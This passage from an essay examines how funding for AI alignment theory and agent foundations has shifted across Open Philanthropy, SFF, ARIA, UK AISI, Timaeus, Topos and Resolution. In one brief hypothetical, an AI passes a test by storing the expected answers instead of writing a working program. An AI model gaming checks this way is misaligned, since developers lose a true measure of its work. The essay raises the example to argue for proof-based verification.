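The forum writer plex makes a harsher version of this argument in *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders*. After a brief look at about five years of Open Philanthropy's grants, plex thought they had been much better before Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, left. In plex's view, too much money now went to model testing, interpretability, and academics whose work "can't possibly scale to strong superintelligence". plex wants the foundation to hire some of the few people who can judge conceptual research on its technical merits. plex also says that Moskovitz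 rules out some grants his staff would like to make, but the examples are community building and policy groups willing to work with the political right, so this probably explains little about funding for theory.

Saying that Open Philanthropy moved away from theory may overstate its early enthusiasm. Its support for MIRI was a long-shot bet even when it was the group's main funder, and it may have become less willing to make such bets once there were many experiments to fund.

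Theorists also lost a source of small grants. plex suspects that the Long-Term Future Fund had little to give because Open Philanthropy had cut its support, and invited the fund's staff to correct this. plex also thinks SFF's long application suits organizations better than individuals. Someone familiar with SFF's process replied that individuals could get money and counted about four in the latest round. The only recipients listed under just their own names in SFF's 2025 table are Lorell, Payor and Wentworth, who are all theorists, so an application process that is harder for individuals particularly disadvantages agent foundations.

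### Growth in the total

Theory's share would have fallen even if funders had kept supporting it at the same level. If Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had kept giving MIRI $4.38 million a year, as it did in 2020 and 2021, that would have been only about 1% of the foundation's AI safety grants in 2025. But its spending on theory seems to have fallen in dollars too. It is hard to say by how much, because most of MIRI's effort in 2020 went into its engineering-heavy program.

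Growth in SFF's total recommendations does not explain the changes in its funding for agent foundations. The total rose only slightly between the second round of 2023 and the 2024 round, from $18.78 million to $19.01 million, while the amount for agent foundations fell by 88%. In 2025 the total rose by 81%, and agent foundations received 16 times as much as the year before.

Some of that recovery only replaced lost salaries. SFF recommended about $800,000 more for agent foundations in 2025 than in the second round of 2023. If MIRI's old team cost about $1 million a year, the field as a whole may have been no better off.

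### Whether there were enough theorists to fund

MIRI's leaders are the clearest example of theorists who lost hope, and Benson-Tilsen and Szucs left the field. SFF's simulation of a larger 2025 budget also suggests a shortage of projects, since agent foundations would have received little of the extra money.

But a lack of money can also cause a shortage of projects. Demski, for example, wanted to continue when MIRI closed the team but could not find funding right away.

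The Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI runs, offers a rough test of how many researchers might work on alignment if someone paid them. It invited proposals from many academic fields and received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Most applicants were surely not proposing agent foundations research, but the response shows that a funder can find new people by advertising outside the existing field. Still, ALTER's long list of interested people yielded few researchers, so money alone would not have produced experienced theorists quickly.

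### Timaeus and Topos

Funders may also have judged the results too weak or too remote from real AI systems. Open Philanthropy said roughly this about MIRI in 2016 and 2017. Timaeus and the Topos Institute, two mathematical groups on SFF's lists, are useful to compare because Timaeus studies trained networks and Topos mostly does not.

Timaeus works on singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the shape of its loss, the number that measures its errors. One quantity in the theory is the local learning coefficient, λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the best. For small ε, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

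V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ

Consider a model with two parameters, x and y. If its loss is x² + y², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If its loss is x² alone and y runs from 0 to 1, they form a strip of area 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. Dividing ε by 100 divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's by only 10. A low λ means that many settings perform almost equally well, which is a sign of a simple solution. Researchers can estimate λ while a real network trains and look for moments when its internal structure changes. By the end of 2024, Timaeus had scaled techniques from the theory to models with billions of parameters.

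Topos works on category theory, which describes how systems fit together. This mathematics could apply to neural networks, but also to power grids or epidemics. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended money for both groups in three rounds in a row.

| Round | Timaeus | Topos Institute |
|---|---|---|
| 2023-H2 | $426,000, plus $29,400 from Lightspeed | $4,000, replaced by a $70,000 Speculation Grant |
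| 2024 | $343,000 | $213,000 |
| 2025 | $276,000, including a $206,000 matching pledge | $220,000, including a $20,000 matching pledge |

SFF probably recommended less for Timaeus in 2025 because Timaeus needed less. Timaeus could count on just $70,000 from SFF without raising outside money, compared with $200,000 for Topos, but its other income, which this table leaves out, was growing fast. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* describes how Timaeus began as a six-month project, with $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors in August 2023. In 2025 it received grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving.

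Topos has had no publicly known comparable success with private funders. The six grants that Longterm Wiki lists for 2022 to 2025, including SFF's, total about $1 million. At SFF, Topos depended on very few people, since the Freedom Track supplied 98% of its recommendations in 2024 and 2025. Mowshowitz, who sat on that track in both years, has helped fund Topos and is glad he did, although he expects that its work "likely amounts to nothing".

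This comparison fits the view that large funders pay for mathematics when it comes with experiments. Timaeus seems to have understood this. *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* asked for money to extend the group's runway from six months to about a year, and proposed projects on "immediate, real-world safety concerns" that could lead to new safety tests.

Quality and reputation could also explain the difference. According to Mowshowitz, the theorists Wentworth and Kosoy and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger praised Timaeus highly, and there was evidence that it had influenced research at leading AI companies. Two groups are too few to separate these causes, but working on real networks makes such a reputation easier to earn because other researchers can try the methods on their own models.

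### Government money

Topos also received money from ARIA, the British agency that funded Kosoy. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program pays for mathematical tools that could help people check whether complex systems are safe. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 projects in the program's theory section, including one led by David Jaz Myers at Topos Research UK. ARIA also funds Topos to develop CatColab, software for building and checking models collaboratively. ARIA does not give the amounts.

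Category theory suits the program unusually well. A power grid, for example, combines continuous physics, software that makes discrete decisions, and perhaps a neural network that controls part of it. Engineers normally describe these in different mathematical languages. *Safeguarded AI* (2026) proposes a common language in which people and AI systems could combine such descriptions and prove things about the whole system. Nora Ammann, who wrote it, co-founded PIBBSS and now directs the program.

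Topos did not need experiments on language models to get government money, but its mathematics had to serve a practical purpose. Agent foundations has a smaller place in ARIA's program. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* marks Kosoy's project, the clearest example, as closed, while the Topos project is still active. New theory projects are unlikely because ARIA had allocated all the money for tools and theory by May 2026 and the program ends in 2027.

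ARIA is more open to agent foundations in its separate opportunity seeds. Besides Kosoy's agenda, two seeds are close to the field: Dovetail Research (a small agent foundations group) and a project on combining physical descriptions of a system with descriptions in terms of its beliefs and goals. The three could receive at most £1.5 million in total. Timaeus also has a seed.

The Alignment Project is a larger source. It started with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy gave less than that, roughly $12 million, to technical alignment and oversight in 2024. OpenAI later added £5.6 million to the fund, whose eventual total averages about £450,000 per project. UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates".

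Several of the grants are for theory. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organization that supports the fund, describes two other projects. Zhijing Jin is using game theory to seek provable guarantees about groups of AI agents, and Linglong Kong is working on the statistics of correcting unwanted behavior with limited data.

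These researchers are professors in established fields, where expert reviewers can judge their mathematics. UK AISI assessed proposals partly on feasibility and on whether people could act on the results, which are difficult criteria to meet for someone still trying to define what an agent is. plex thought the Alignment Project might be one of the best funders, but that most of its priorities seemed to avoid the hardest part of alignment, and suggested adding agent foundations as a research area.

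British public money has therefore increased funding for alignment theory but done little for agent foundations. The money may also be temporary. UK AISI had planned a second round for summer 2026, but according to its *The Alignment Project*, a similar program is now unlikely that year. One reason may be that several members of the team that ran the fund have left to start a new research organization.

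### Short forecasts

Some funders say that faster AI progress has changed what they fund. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the program's director, said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He therefore wanted projects that would have an effect sooner, and chose computer security partly because it produces results quickly. Mowshowitz gave agent foundations less weight in SFF's 2024 round for a similar reason, and forecasts of rapid AI progress also influenced MIRI's leaders.

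Some agent-foundations researchers accept part of this argument. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026) says the team's work is "unlikely to be very useful" if someone builds superintelligence soon. It says the same of most AI safety work and adds that slowing the race to superintelligence is generally more important than technical research.

Yet SFF recommended far more for agent foundations in 2025 than in 2024, although AI timeline forecasts had not lengthened. Mowshowitz was a Recommender in both years and still valued the research in 2025. Short timelines give funders a reason to prefer quick projects, but they can't explain why money for theory rose sharply. Which researchers became available and who served as Recommenders probably mattered more.

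A funder who expects powerful AI within a few years might also support theory now if AI could do much of the theoretical work. Coefficient Giving's largest grant for alignment theory is based on that possibility.

### AI systems that prove theorems

Timaeus announced in June 2026 that it was merging into Resolution, a nonprofit it founded with researchers from UK AISI's alignment team. Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving, who was UK AISI's chief scientist and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured university post to work on singular learning theory. They want 40 to 80 staff within two years.

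In Resolution's launch statement, Hoogland, who led Timaeus, writes that the founders think experiments at AI companies are unlikely to provide confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that it will be safe. They want to develop theory that could provide this confidence, and plan to use AI heavily to produce it. Because AI can generate far more research than people can read, researchers need a way to tell which results are promising. The founders argue that theory can help with this, since they consider one proof worth many experiments.

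Suppose a developer rewards an AI for writing a program that sorts lists, and tests the program on a hundred examples. The AI could pass by storing the hundred answers. If it must instead supply a formal proof that the program sorts every possible list, a small proof checker will reject this approach. Dalrymple makes the same point about ARIA's tools. ARIA moved £18 million to these tools from training specialized AI models because it expected general models to acquire the necessary skills anyway.

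A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe any AI that people will build. Ammann expects the assumptions and safety requirements to need the most careful human attention as AI produces more proofs. Much of the difficulty in agent foundations is finding the right definitions. Good definitions could become more valuable if AI can quickly prove what follows from them, but the proofs wouldn't supply the definitions. Members of Resolution's agent foundations team joined partly to see whether AI would speed up their research, and it is not yet clear how much it will.

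Automation also changes how much money a theory group can use. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million, with another $52 million depending on hiring and the need for computing power. If each employee cost $200,000, a staff of 80 would cost $16 million a year, so Resolution must be planning for large computing bills, higher pay, several years of work, or some combination. CORAL, by comparison, spends about $400,000 a year.

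Resolution does not say how much its agent foundations team will get, but 2% of the base grant would be more than SFF recommended in 2025 for all seven agent foundations projects combined. The team plans to study concepts, trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory, which are close to the subjects MIRI stopped funding in 2024. Coefficient Giving, which did the most to reduce theory's share of funding, is Resolution's only funder so far, so it is probably now paying for agent foundations.

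This is a good reason to doubt that the foundation had rejected theory in principle. But Resolution also does experiments, needs a large budget, and has founders with impressive careers, so it is much easier for a big foundation to support than a pair of independent mathematicians. plex's complaint that the foundation relies on visible signs of quality may therefore still be right.

### The case for more theory, and who would use it

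plex's main argument for theory is that people need to understand a dangerous design before anyone builds it, because they cannot safely test an AI strong enough to take over. plex also supports a seminar to teach about 35 people the foundations of alignment. Some of them could warn policymakers about predictable problems, and others could help shape new organizations if much more money arrives. They could also help AI companies that plan to have AI solve alignment, because somebody must first explain what a solution would require.

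Mowshowitz supports funding agent foundations for a different reason. He thinks future AI will probably grow out of language models, but he would prefer a design that people could understand mathematically, and agent foundations might lead to one. Even if it does not, decision theory and game theory could help people handle the arrival of powerful AI. He considers these problems worth funding even if work on them typically makes too little progress to matter. He also advises donors to look for good work that others find hard to understand, since large funders have probably already paid for the obvious choices.

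His main worry is still that theorists will work "into the void", and he raises it again about Focal, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that studies how AI agents could cooperate. More money alone would not solve this. Timaeus avoided it by turning its mathematics into measurements that other researchers could use, and ARIA ties its theory to engineering projects. Orthogonal and many independent theorists have no such users for their work.

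Resolution's agent foundations team will work alongside people who run experiments and build automated research systems, and who may try out the team's ideas. Resolution will also use a small part of its base grant to support alignment research elsewhere. Theorists outside Resolution could then have their work judged by people who know the mathematics, which is what plex wanted Open Philanthropy to provide.
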